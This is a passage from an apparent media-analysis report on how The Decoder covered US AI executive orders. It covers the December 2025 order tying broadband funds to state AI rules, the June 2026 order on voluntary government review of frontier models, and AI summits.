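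The Decoder's *Trump signs executive order threatening funding cuts over state AI rules*, an unsigned short, focuses on the funding threat. States with conflicting laws could lose access to a $42 billion broadband fund. The short names Colorado's anti-discrimination rules as a target and reports that Google and OpenAI welcomed the move toward national standards. It omits the task force, a serious gap because a successful lawsuit can stop a law even in a state willing to give up the money.

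This short article is better than the much longer one on Biden's order in one respect, because it names a critic. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, warned of a "lawless Wild West" and thought the order might violate the Constitution. The Decoder was blunter in an article on a White House plan for federal rules that would override state rules. It described the plan in the headline as giving Big Tech what "it lobbied for" and reported critics' fears that power over AI would be concentrated in the Trump administration. The copy of that article has no confirmed byline either, so its sharper tone can't be credited to Schreiner.

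In June 2026 Trump moved partway back toward oversight. He signed an order on the most advanced models less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony because of concerns about a similar policy (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The order asks companies to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Much of the rest concerns computer security. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists military and civilian government systems among those that agencies must protect first.

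In one way this goes further than Biden's order, which required companies to report on their own tests. Under Trump's order, officials can examine the model directly and may find something its developer missed. But companies take part voluntarily, so a developer with a worrying model can decline. Beyer objected that powerful models could still reach the public without a meaningful review, according to *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), a report on the legal news site JURIST. He also criticized the lack of clear guidance on what should happen once a review finds a threat. This second objection is harder to answer because it applies even if every company cooperates.

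Searches found no piece by Schreiner on the December 2025 order, and no article in The Decoder on the June 2026 one.

### International summits

Governments have also discussed AI at global summits at Bletchley Park in Britain, in Seoul, in Paris and, in February 2026, in New Delhi (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Searches found no confirmed report by Schreiner on any of these summits, so there is no summit coverage to examine for a European perspective. His shorts on Willner and the data centers don't mention Europe.
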